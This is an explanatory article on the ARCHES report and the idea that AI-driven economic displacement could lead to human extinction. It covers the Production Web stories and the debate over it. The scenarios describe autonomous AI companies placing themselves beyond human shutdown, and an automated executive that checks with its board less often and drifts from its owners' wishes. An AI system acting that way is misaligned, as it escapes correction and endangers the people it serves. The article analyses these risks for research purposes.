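# Economic displacement of humans as a hazardous social condition in the ARCHES report

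## What ARCHES is and how it defines economic displacement

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), is a report on how artificial intelligence could lead to human extinction and what technical research might make that less likely. When it came out, Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Economic displacement of humans is one of the report's four "hazardous social conditions", which are not extinction events themselves but would each make one more likely. In this condition, AI systems have taken over most economic roles, leaving most people without the power to bid for humanity's preservation.

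Critch and Krueger wrote mainly for AI researchers who already had some interest in existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction. In the preface they say they are not trying to show that AI is likely to cause extinction, or that preventing this should take priority over other ethical aims. They add later that the catastrophes they describe are not forecasts. They also thought the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity's survival. The six-paragraph passage on displacement illustrates one way things could go wrong, and it gives no probability or date.

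Most of the report consists of twenty-nine research directions. Critch and Krueger arranged them first by how many people hand over a task and how many AI systems take it on, from one person with one system to many people with many systems, and then by whether the research would help people understand, instruct or control the systems. One direction for a single person and a single system is to make the system's decisions explainable to its user. The last direction, for many people and many systems, concerns economic and social roles in which nobody would gain much by replacing a human with an AI system. The report discusses how research in each direction could backfire. It uses extinction as its measure throughout and leaves out lesser catastrophes, because people can agree fairly easily on what extinction is and that they would rather avoid it.

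### Prepotent AI and MPAI

Much of the earlier writing on AI risk started from superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect far smarter than the best human minds at almost everything. Critch and Krueger thought a less demanding concept was enough. They took the word "prepotent", which ordinarily means very powerful or predominant, and gave it a technical definition with two conditions.

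Prepotent AI meets two conditions, impact and unstoppability. The impact condition is that deploying the AI would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The unstoppability condition is that no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if every one of them suddenly agreed that it should stop. Altering the form of the change does not count as stopping it. AI that meets only the impact condition is roughly what the funder Open Philanthropy called "transformative AI", and people might still undo what it does. They could not undo the change caused by prepotent AI, though they might still steer it in a direction they can live with.

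Critch and Krueger name three capabilities that could make an AI technology prepotent. It might outperform all the world's scientists and engineers combined at independent research. It might copy itself and use up physical resources faster than governments could react. Or it might persuade nations to give up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. None of these requires high intelligence in every domain, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent animal by getting past its immune system. CHAI's announcement, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020), accordingly presents prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and likely to arrive earlier. The announcement also calls the resulting threat "arguably inevitable", which is a stronger claim than any Critch and Krueger commit to in the report.

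Two details in ARCHES's definitions matter a great deal for economics. An "AI system" is any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units or their makers cooperate, so the software of a thousand rival companies can count as one system. "Deployment" includes the moment when something already in use becomes prepotent. If firms automated one by one, their combined software could therefore become prepotent years after the first firm began, without anyone switching on a single dangerous machine.

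Misaligned prepotent AI, or MPAI, is prepotent AI whose deployment would create conditions that the human species cannot survive. "Misaligned" ordinarily covers any AI that acts against the values of the people it should serve, but humanity has no agreed set of values, so Critch and Krueger drew the line at survival. This makes the definition coarse, since a prepotent AI that kept a few million people alive in misery would not be MPAI. They also leave open what it means for a system to "bring about" fatal conditions, for instance when one AI builds another and the second does the damage. That question is harder to dismiss when the harm comes from an economy of many companies, each contributing a little, than when it comes from a single machine.

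### The human fragility argument

Critch and Krueger use the human fragility argument to explain why we should expect AI that nobody can stop to be AI that nobody can survive. The argument begins with the human body, which needs oxygen in the air, liquid water, complex food it can digest, and temperature, air pressure and radiation within narrow limits. It also needs an environment free of many poisons. Machines can tolerate a wider range of conditions. They already work on the sea floor, in space and on Mars, where people would need machines to keep them alive.

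Prepotent AI, by definition, changes the whole planet in a way that people cannot reverse. If such changes build up over time, many of them would eventually push some condition that people depend on outside the range they can tolerate. Each particular way this could happen is unlikely, but there are many ways, and any one would be enough. Critch and Krueger offer no figures, but to illustrate with made-up numbers, if there were ten independent conditions, each with a one-in-ten chance of being breached, the chance of breaching at least one would be about 65%. They compare an arbitrary prepotent AI to an arbitrary planet, where you would not expect to be able to breathe.

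Critch and Krueger acknowledge that the conclusion depends almost entirely on the word "arbitrary". It holds for prepotent AI deployed "absent any effort to render it safe to humanity". More and better-coordinated effort would lower the risk, but they decline to guess how much would be enough. They cite conflicting research. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that tightly coupled, complex systems should be expected to fail. Researchers studying high-reliability organisations, however, have found hazardous systems that ran for decades without an incident.

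In a 2020 review of the report in the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah objected that a generally intelligent AI could easily keep humans alive if it "wanted" to, just as people who remake a landscape could easily preserve habitat for deer. The ten conditions in the sum above would then not be independent, since one decision to protect people would protect all ten. Shah thinks the outcome depends on what sort of AI gets built. If developers build systems that try to do what humanity wants, people are probably fine. But if many systems each serve their own users, and those users are in conflict, the combined effect looks more random and extinction looks more like the default.

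That seems right, but it narrows the argument more than it refutes it. The human fragility argument is weak when applied to a single, carefully designed AI, but stronger when applied to many uncoordinated systems, which is the case that matters for economic displacement. Even in that case, "random" is probably too strong, because company owners need air and food like everyone else, though this only matters while they are still in charge.

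### Two tiers of risk

Critch and Krueger classify risks by how many causal steps they are from human extinction. Tier 1 risks, which are one step away, are events in which misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI) is deployed. Tier 2 risks are social conditions that make these events more likely, so they are two steps away.

They divide Tier 1 by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the developers:

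- Uncoordinated MPAI development (Type 1a): no single team was mainly responsible for developing the MPAI.
- Unrecognized prepotence (Type 1b): a single team was responsible, but failed to see that its technology was or would become prepotent.
- Unrecognized misalignment (Type 1c): the team saw the prepotence and missed the fact that people could not survive it.
- Involuntary MPAI deployment (Type 1d): the team understood both dangers, and the deployment happened without its permission, perhaps through an accident or a theft.
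- Voluntary MPAI deployment (Type 1e): the team let it happen, out of indifference, malice or moral confusion.

Critch and Krueger rightly call this list exhaustive, because the questions place every possible MPAI deployment in one of the types. Type 1a covers every case with no "team" whose knowledge and intentions one could ask about, which would include an automated economy.

Tier 2 has four entries. Unsafe development races (Type 2a) are competitions between AI developers that lead them to take risks society would call irresponsible. Type 2b is economic displacement of humans. Human enfeeblement (Type 2c) is the physical or mental weakening of people through AI assistance or interference. "ESAI discourse impairment" (Type 2d) is when a society can no longer talk sensibly about extinction risk from AI, for example because the subject has become a marker of party loyalty. Critch and Krueger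 state that this list is not exhaustive.

Critch has since reclassified AI risks twice. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), written with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, begins much as Tier 1 does, by asking whether any unified group is accountable for the technology. Critch and Russell acknowledge that a taxonomy can be exhaustive without being informative, as it would be if it sorted all risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts by who, if anyone, intends to kill. Neither taxonomy has a separate heading for economic displacement, but the loss of people's economic role drives the main story in *TASRA*'s branch where nobody is accountable and in the 2025 paper's branch where nobody intends harm. Critch's interest in the idea has, if anything, grown since he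 classified it as a background condition.

### What "no power to bid" means

ARCHES defines Type 2b as scenarios in which most people "have no power to bid for the continued preservation of the human species" because AI systems have displaced most humans economically. In a market, land, water and energy tend to go to whoever offers the most for them, so someone who wants a valley to stay farmland can bid money for it. A group of workers or customers can also get its way by threatening to take its labour or business elsewhere. A person who earns nothing, owns nothing and buys nothing that any seller would miss can do neither. In Type 2b scenarios, most people are in that position.

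In Critch and Krueger's wording, economically displaced people lose the power to bid for the survival of the species. The *Summary of AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, one reader's digest, instead describes them as losing the power to bid for "human values", which is looser and much broader. Critch and Krueger's wording would not cover a world that had become ugly or unjust but in which people could still pay to keep the air breathable.

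The word "most" in the definition allows for a few people to stay rich. In the story that Critch and Tsimerman tell, a tiny fraction of humans still count economically because they own robots, but this does not help everyone else. A person can also be out of work and keep plenty of bidding power from savings, shares or a pension. Citizens who earn nothing can still vote, and a government can tax machines and spend the money on their behalf, but the definition does not account for this. Critch and Krueger later avoid the difficulty by imagining that autonomous corporations, companies that AI systems run without human managers or workers, have outcompeted every kind of human institution.

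### How displacement differs from an unemployment crisis

The idea that automation could cause mass unemployment was already familiar by 2020, and Critch and Krueger cite several earlier works on it, including Martin Ford's 2013 article on whether AI could create an unemployment crisis, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's *The Second Machine Age* (2014), Calum Chace's *The Economic Singularity* (2016), and Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2017). Frey and Osborne had made the best-known estimate in a 2013 working paper, which estimated that recent advances in machine learning and robotics could automate 47% of jobs.

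ARCHES treats what this literature describes as the start of the problem. If AI systems gradually replace human workers, it says, the result could be an economy in which non-human entities do most of the trading and consuming. Machine consumption is the new element. An unemployed person on benefits is still a customer whom companies have to please, but once machines also do most of the buying, people matter little as either workers or customers. Critch and Krueger accept that many people would find even this future bleak, but they do not yet count it as a threat to humanity's survival. It becomes such a threat only if the machine economy can also sustain and expand itself without people. This fits the tiers, in which displacement is a hazard two steps from extinction and something else has to go wrong first.

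Present-day labour statistics are therefore only indirect evidence about Type 2b, and they are mixed. Frey and Osborne reconsidered their own position in 2023. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets but is not likely to cause widespread automation and job displacement* reports their view that bottlenecks in deploying the technology would prevent the complete replacement of humans at work. Using newer American data, Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations whose tasks AI can do, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing their jobs any faster.

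Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment among new American graduates in June, July and August 2026, compared either with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate, but this broader rate showed no significant rise that summer either. This finding and Kaymak's can both be true, because Kaymak compared occupations while Fairlie and Wu compared groups of people by age and education. Both studies describe workers whom employers still hire, though sometimes after a longer wait, and who can spend their wages as they like. Critch and Krueger's hazard starts with conditions far more severe than these, and the unemployment rate would be a poor measure of it because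 it does not record what people own or whether anyone needs them as customers.

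## Why people would be replaced, and what could keep them in economic roles

In the last of their research directions, Critch and Krueger explain why people would lose economic roles. They call roles that are safe from replacement "human-compatible equilibria". They begin with the example of Alice, who runs a small business and writes a blog to attract clients. Many of her competitors have hired search engine optimisation firms to make their web pages rank highly on Google. Alice hires one too, at first only for the layout. When she falls too far behind in the rankings, she lets the firm choose her headlines as well, and eventually it writes whole posts by imitating more successful companies.

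Nobody forces Alice to do this. Each step makes sense given what her competitors have already done, and puts more pressure on them in turn. She still owns the business and keeps the profits, and the firm that replaced her could consist entirely of people. The story shows how replacement happens, but it falls well short of Type 2b because Alice loses her role without losing any bargaining power.

Critch and Krueger give three reasons why a human may be unable to keep a role. The human may be too slow compared with the software, or may make worse decisions. The human also cannot produce a record of their internal processes, as a computer can, so others may trust them less and make worse deals with them. The list omits cost, although an employer might well replace someone as fast and capable as the machine if the machine were cheaper.

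The point about inspection is the least obvious, and most of the mathematics in this research direction concerns it. You can run a program a thousand times on test cases before relying on it, which you can't do with a job applicant. But programs aren't always transparent to everybody. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, note that outsiders can often query an AI model without being able to see its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They also count company bylaws and government constitutions among the devices that let others see what a player is committed to. People were making themselves partly readable long before computers, so their disadvantage is a matter of degree.

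### Program equilibrium

Critch and Krueger use program equilibrium, a concept Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, to make the idea of a secure role precise. Two players each submit a computer program, and the programs read each other's code and then play a game on the players' behalf. The pair of programs is in equilibrium if neither player could do better by replacing their own program after seeing the other's. The other program stays the same, but it may treat a replacement differently because it reads the replacement's code.

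The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side either cooperates or defects. Suppose each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In the ordinary one-off game, each side gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both defect and get 1.

Now suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player earns 3. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects. The player who switched then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium, unlike in the ordinary game.

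A person taking one of the places has no program text to show, so the program defects against her and she gets at most 1, however honest she is. Anyone choosing between her and a copy of the program would get at least 2 less by sending her, even if she were quick and had excellent judgement.

But the example puts almost everyone at a disadvantage, including other machines. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Critch points out that adding a comment to one copy of the code makes the other copy defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the code works. An AI system from a different company would do no better than a human. The person could also submit the program herself and collect the 3. Like Alice, she would lose the job of playing but keep the winnings, so much depends on who owns the programs.

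### Putting a human into the equilibrium

A human is not a program, so Critch and Krueger use a program that models how a human makes decisions. They informally define a human-compatible equilibrium as a triple (H, P, Q), in which H is the human, P is the program that models H, and Q is an AI system. P and Q must be in program equilibrium, and P's play against Q must be an excellent predictor of H's play against Q. If both conditions hold, there is some assurance that the relationship between the human and the AI system will be stable. The degree of assurance depends on how far people and Q can rely on P as a model of H.

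This definition is demanding because P and Q are in equilibrium only if no other program, including any AI system, would do better in P's place. If the game rewards speed, a faster program will do better than an accurate model of a slow human. P therefore has to behave like a person and still perform so well that no machine could do better. Critch and Krueger acknowledge the worry that any such P would be "prohibitively different from a human being".

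The human can meet the condition without being the best at anything. Suppose that P and Q each cooperate with the other and defect against everything else. If a cleverer machine took P's place, Q would defect against it, and the machine would get at most 1, whereas P gets 3. P's position is therefore secure, but only because somebody built Q to favour P. The equilibrium also covers just the two of them, so a third company could still build a system that deals with anyone, and customers might prefer that company.

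The accuracy of the prediction also matters. Suppose the human defects one time in ten when P would have cooperated. With the payoffs above, Q averages 2.7 by cooperating with her, far better than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, so the deal is still worth making. But Q would get 3 from a program that always cooperated, so if it could deal with only one partner, it would choose the program over her.

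Critch and Krueger's hope that such equilibria are possible rests on a result Critch published in 2019, which replaces the test for identical text with a search for proofs. A program of this kind looks for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When two of these programs meet, each one's decision seems to depend on the other's, and if they simply simulated each other, they would continue until they ran out of memory (a "stack overflow").

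Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, avoids this problem. It says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If there were a proof of it, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both programs cooperate. Critch extended the theorem to programs that search only for proofs of limited length, and showed that they cooperate if the limit is high enough. The programs' code does not have to match, because they search for proofs about each other's behaviour.

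Critch and Krueger call it a "natural and actionable next step" to build an equilibrium of this kind with a human in it. Researchers would first use models from cognitive science as stand-ins for the human, and AI systems might later use such models to judge whether the humans around them are cooperative. The aim is to keep people from being excluded from a machine economy merely because they cannot prove mathematically that they are trustworthy.

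Some later work has made parts of this easier. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies programs that simulate each other instead of searching for proofs. One of them cooperates with a small fixed probability and otherwise copies what the other program does in a simulation. If that probability is 5%, the chain of nested simulations ends after about twenty programs on average. The method works even on programs that are hard to interpret. This could be useful here because a realistic model of a person might be easy to run but nearly impossible to prove anything about.

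Duclaux and colleagues have since checked proof-based cooperation using the proof assistant Lean. They also relaxed the requirement that each program see the other's exact code, giving it only a set of probabilities about which program it is facing. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency led to more cooperation. This is mildly encouraging for people, who can offer a track record but not their source code. But the players are still programs, and a person would need a reliable P before the results applied to her. Critch and Krueger warned that research on equilibria could help people build networks of AI systems that deal stably with one another and badly with humans. Results about cooperation between programs contribute to that outcome at least as directly as they help people.

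### A reward for being human

Critch and Krueger also mention a solution that needs no mathematics, in which the other party asks "Are you human?" and rewards only those who are. They call this example trivial and ask, without answering, whether it is the only sort of game in which a human would be irreplaceable in practice.

A hypothetical example shows how large such a reward would have to be. Suppose a person produces work worth 10 at a cost of 6, while an AI system produces work worth 9 at a cost of 1. The employer makes 4 with the person and 8 with the AI system, so the person loses the role despite doing better work. The reward must be at least 4 to remove the employer's reason to switch. If the AI system's work became worth 12 at the same cost, the employer would make 11 with it, and the reward would have to rise to 7.

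If the firm raises prices to cover the original 4, a rival that is free of the rule can use the machine, save that sum and charge less. If the government pays, the firm can match its rival, but taxpayers bear the cost. Either way, the rule becomes harder to keep as the gap grows, especially if some countries don't have one. It would be harder still if firms had to compete with companies that have no human staff, like those in Critch's later Production Web story. This fits Critch and Krueger's view that avoiding displacement calls for "coordination mechanisms", though they do not design one.

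The test would also be easy to get around. Alice could truthfully say that she is human while the firm wrote every word of her blog. A rule that protected writers would require checking who did the writing, which is much harder than checking whether a human's name is on the page.

People can sometimes keep a role without a rule to protect it. If the whole cost of 6 is pay, a worker who accepts 2 is as profitable as the machine, though 2 may not cover rent and food. Some customers also want a worker because they are human, as many people do with a nurse or a live musician. If those customers will pay 4 more for a person, no reward is necessary. I expect this preference to be the most durable protection, but it depends on the customers being people with money to spend.

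### What AI can do, and what has happened to jobs

The incentive to replace people depends on whether machines can do the work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each AI agent got the client's brief and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

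By mid-2026 the best result was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Better models explain only part of this rise. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours, a desktop with over thirty professional applications, and a second agent to criticise their work. It also let the top model spend up to $150 per project, which is not far below the median human fee. On small jobs, the machine's cost advantage may be much narrower than the 1 against 6 in the example above.

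The index measures the ability to do a task. It leaves out physical work, projects that require talking to people, and search engine optimisation, the service Alice bought, because judges would have to wait to see the results. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that tasks like those in the index are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can take over a whole profession.

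Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, has since tested AI on its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on average. Hong's 2026 follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, covers the next round, which included newer models such as Fable 5.2. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These results come from one small organisation, but they suggest that a model that can complete two-fifths of freelance projects cannot yet directly replace a colleague.

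Employment records measure whether employers have fewer people on the payroll. The best-known American study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), used records from the payroll company ADP. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers had held steady. Quasa's *AI’s 19% Entry-Level Employment Gap, Explained* (2026), a secondary account of the study's August 2026 revision, puts the gap at about 19%. It adds that the revised analysis found no widespread displacement across the economy and did not establish that AI caused the gap.

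*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses Danish records to compare employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 with the path each firm was already on. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further behind its earlier path than employment at firms that had not adopted AI. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people but did not lay off more. The effect was too small to show up in total Danish employment.

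Other European studies have similar findings. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. They also found that fewer contracts were ending, and that total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. In Germany, the ifo Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) reports that employment has fallen among people starting careers in exposed occupations, while overall employment has been stable.

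Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in American graduates' unemployment in summer 2026. They did find some evidence of a link between unemployment that year and how easily people could do an occupation remotely. The Remote Labor Index covers this kind of work, but the evidence for the link is weak compared with their main result.

These studies suggest that some employers are hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do, while most existing workers are keeping their jobs. Pay has barely changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues and Bonin and colleagues both found that employers adjusted employment rather than wages, so there is little sign yet that workers are keeping their roles by accepting lower pay. The gap between what AI can do and what employers have done with it may also be partly due to delay. The Danish firms had been using AI for about two years before their shortfall reached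 6%, and the largest jump on the Remote Labor Index came after these employment records end.

None of these studies measures the loss of influence that defines Type 2b. A measure of influence would have to show how much companies would lose if people refused to work for them or buy from them, and how that amount was changing. Employment figures do not even capture every lost role. They would miss Alice's, because she still has her business.

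## How an economy without people could become fatal to them

People without economic influence would be in a weak position, but weakness alone does not kill anyone. Critch and Krueger get from displacement to extinction in three short paragraphs, by imagining an economy run by autonomous corporations. The argument goes like this:

1. Autonomous corporations outcompete and replace human institutions. Idealistic people might set up the early ones to make an industry more transparent or efficient.
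2. The corporations spread from finance, supply chains and manufacturing into mining, oil drilling and forestry, which lets them supply one another with raw materials.
3. Some combination of them becomes able to sustain and expand an economy entirely without humans.
4. People lose their trade leverage, because the corporations no longer need anything from them.
5. The machine economy as a whole becomes prepotent.
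6. Its use of resources, its waste, or both endanger people by default, as the human fragility argument predicts.
7. No person or organisation is responsible for deploying this economy, so safety measures may be badly lacking. This makes it a case of uncoordinated MPAI development (Type 1a).

The one exception Critch and Krueger allow is that the leading corporations might coordinate to provide, or at least leave room for, something like social assistance and environmental protection for people, "for reasons not driven by the humans' economic output". They would need to coordinate because a corporation that paid for clean water on its own would have higher costs than its rivals. Critch and Krueger do not say what the reasons might be. The law or the corporations' owners or designers could require such support, but only if people had kept some non-economic power.

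An economy without any humans would also require very capable technology. Robots would have to repair drilling rigs and power lines, and the Remote Labor Index does not cover such physical work.

### Trade leverage

Trade leverage is the influence people have over others who would be worse off if those people refused to trade. For workers, a rough measure is the share of a company's inputs that people supply, multiplied by the extra cost of a substitute. Suppose, for example, that people supply 50% of a company's inputs and machines that could replace them cost 100% more. If everyone refuses to work, the company's costs rise by 50%. If people supply only 2% of the inputs and the substitute costs 10% more, costs rise by 0.2%.

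For a company with sales of 100 and costs of 90, the 50% rise turns a profit of 10 into a loss of 35, while the 0.2% rise only reduces it to 9.82. Better machines tend to reduce both the share people supply and the cost of replacing them. Halving both cuts people's leverage to a quarter, so it can shrink quickly.

Customers have leverage too, but less of it when a company can sell to machines instead. If people buy 60% of a company's output and the company could sell the same goods to machines for 10% less, a complete boycott by people would cost it 6% of its revenue.

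This arithmetic holds only if a substitute is available. If the 2% includes the only technicians who can repair the generators, their refusal stops production, however small their share of the costs. It also depends on people acting together. A single worker who refuses has much less leverage, because the company can hire another human.

### From lost leverage to lost control

The weakest step in the argument is the move from lost economic leverage to prepotence, which means that even a united humanity could not stop the system. People with nothing to sell can still pass laws, levy taxes, enforce property rights and send soldiers to cut off the electricity, just as governments shut down drug laboratories without being their customers.

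Critch and Krueger write only that the loss of leverage "could constitute prepotence", and they cite Alan Turing's 1951 talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* in support. In a passage they quote earlier in the report, Turing supposes that thinking machines are possible and predicts that they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He says the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so we should expect them to take control at some stage.

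This passage is about superior intellect and does not mention trade, companies or resources. The quotation leaves out a few lines in which Turing mentions jobs. He expected intellectuals to oppose the machines for fear of losing their work, and thought they were probably mistaken because they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. Turing therefore supports the conclusion that machines might take control, but not the economic argument for it.

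Growth better explains how an economy without people could become fatal to them. Suppose a machine economy starts at 1% the size of the human economy and doubles every year, while the human economy stays the same size. Within seven years it would be larger than the human economy, with factories and an energy supply to match. But governments would have most of those seven years to act, so the argument needs a reason why they would not.

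### The Production Web

Critch offered an explanation in March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means that many parties have powerful AI, rather than one. Critch describes Type 2b as a "slippery slope toward automation-driven extinction" and tells several versions of a story about a "Production Web" of automated companies.

In version 1a, technology companies sell software that helps managers run a business, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their job. Companies that hold back from using it fall behind, and the most automated companies, in materials, property, construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with each other and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

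At this point people seem to be doing well, because the companies sell them plenty of goods very cheaply. This makes it hard to take the companies to court, since antitrust policy is based on consumer benefit. The companies also stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and switch to digital currencies that leave regulators with little to audit. By the time everyone realises that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, their facilities are too widespread, well defended and closely tied to people's basic needs for anyone to stop the companies. They no longer have to keep people happy, and they gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

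Version 1c gives banks and governments a more active role. Banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either do the same or lose importance. When some citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

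In these stories, people are still customers when they lose control, and they cannot act because they need the companies. This is more convincing than the idea that they cannot act because the companies do not need them. But the governments in version 1c fail because people disagree, and that is not enough for prepotence. Only the well-defended facilities would defeat a united humanity, and neither version explains how the companies got these defences, though in a faster version the companies fortify their factories against one another. ARCHES mentions a possibility closer to version 1c, in which humanity could prevent its extinction at every point and never does, but does not focus on it.

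Critch calls the process behind the stories a "robust agent-agnostic process". It is robust because it continues when disturbed, and agent-agnostic because it does not much matter who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times. It may be easier to keep one friend away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by changing hers.

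In the Production Web, competition keeps the process going. In another version of the story, companies automate engineers before managers, but the outcome is the same because faster companies still outcompete slower ones. Critch argues that making one company safe, or closing it, would not be enough. People would also need to reduce the competitive pressure and find ways for companies to cooperate more.

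This assumes that competition is very efficient. One reviewer objected that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel, but thought more work on the post's stories could deal with most of these problems. Employment records so far also suggest that competition works slowly.

### Whether automated companies would serve their shareholders

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in the comments on Critch's post. He argued that if each company's AI did what the shareholders wanted, the company would still automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as possible, but the proceeds would go to the shareholders. An automated chief executive that could foresee a disaster would tell the board. If the shareholders' food or oxygen ran short, the AI would put as much effort into securing more as it had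 put into building factories.

Christiano accepted that competition might force companies to reinvest most of what they earn. But he thought preserving what humans value would cost very little by comparison, so companies that did it would hardly fall behind. In his view, the story is dangerous only to the extent that the AI systems are misaligned with the people they work for, which is the problem alignment researchers already study.

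Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He imagined an automated chief executive that regularly checks its decisions with the board. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells it to check less often. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law may make harder. Small departures from what the owners want then accumulate. Critch pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives practically zero. He agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but thought that companies that ignored human values could gain an early lead.

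Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owners happy while drifting away from what they want is a standard example of misalignment. He seems right. In his multiplication, Critch also assumes that errors compound and nobody corrects them, but board members running out of drinking water would have good reason to bring back the checks, if they still could.

Critch's case is stronger when a company's profits go to its owners but the damage it does falls on everyone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a thousand companies each have a thousand different shareholders, so that a million people own one share each. Each company can gain 100 by polluting, which does 1,000 in damage, spread equally across the million people. Its own shareholders together gain 100 and bear only 1 of the damage, so an AI that served them faithfully would pollute. If all the companies do this, each person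 gains 0.1 from their share and loses 1 to pollution. Everyone ends up worse off, even though everyone is a shareholder and every AI is perfectly aligned with its company's shareholders.

More automation does not necessarily make such problems worse. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an economy in which AI systems divert some of their capacity away from useful work. If the amount of AI is fixed, further automation makes useful work more rewarding, so the systems divert less capacity and a loss that affects everyone becomes less likely. Adding more AI afterwards can increase diversion and cancel out the improvement.

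### Whether owners and voters would keep control

Pollution laws exist to deal with cases like the one above, so the danger depends largely on whether governments would still listen to people whose labour nobody needed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which Krueger also co-authored, argues that governments would have less and less reason to.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the ways people keep economies and governments serving human interests. Some are explicit, such as votes, strikes and boycotts. Others are implicit, because an economy or government that relies on people has to give them some of what they want. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour, so companies mostly make what people want without anyone having to organise a campaign.

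Governments also depend on citizens for taxes, and on soldiers and police officers who may refuse an order. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue and machines did most of the policing, a government could ignore its citizens much more easily. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which rely on oil revenue or similar income and tend to be less accountable. Redistribution would replace lost wages, but it would also give the government leverage over everyone who depended on its payments.

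Oil states are better evidence for a loss of accountability than for extinction. Some Gulf monarchies tax their citizens lightly and support them generously. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But people still run all these countries and staff their armies, so these cases are weak evidence about a government that needs people for neither.

Owning shares might not protect people for long either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's point that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. However, many aristocrats stayed rich, and losing influence to a newer elite is much less severe than starving.

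Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well on dividends or state payments while AI systems control more and more of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because markets stop maintaining the supply chains they rely on. Kulveit and colleagues regard a permanent loss of control as an existential catastrophe in itself, whereas ARCHES would count only an outcome that humanity could not survive.

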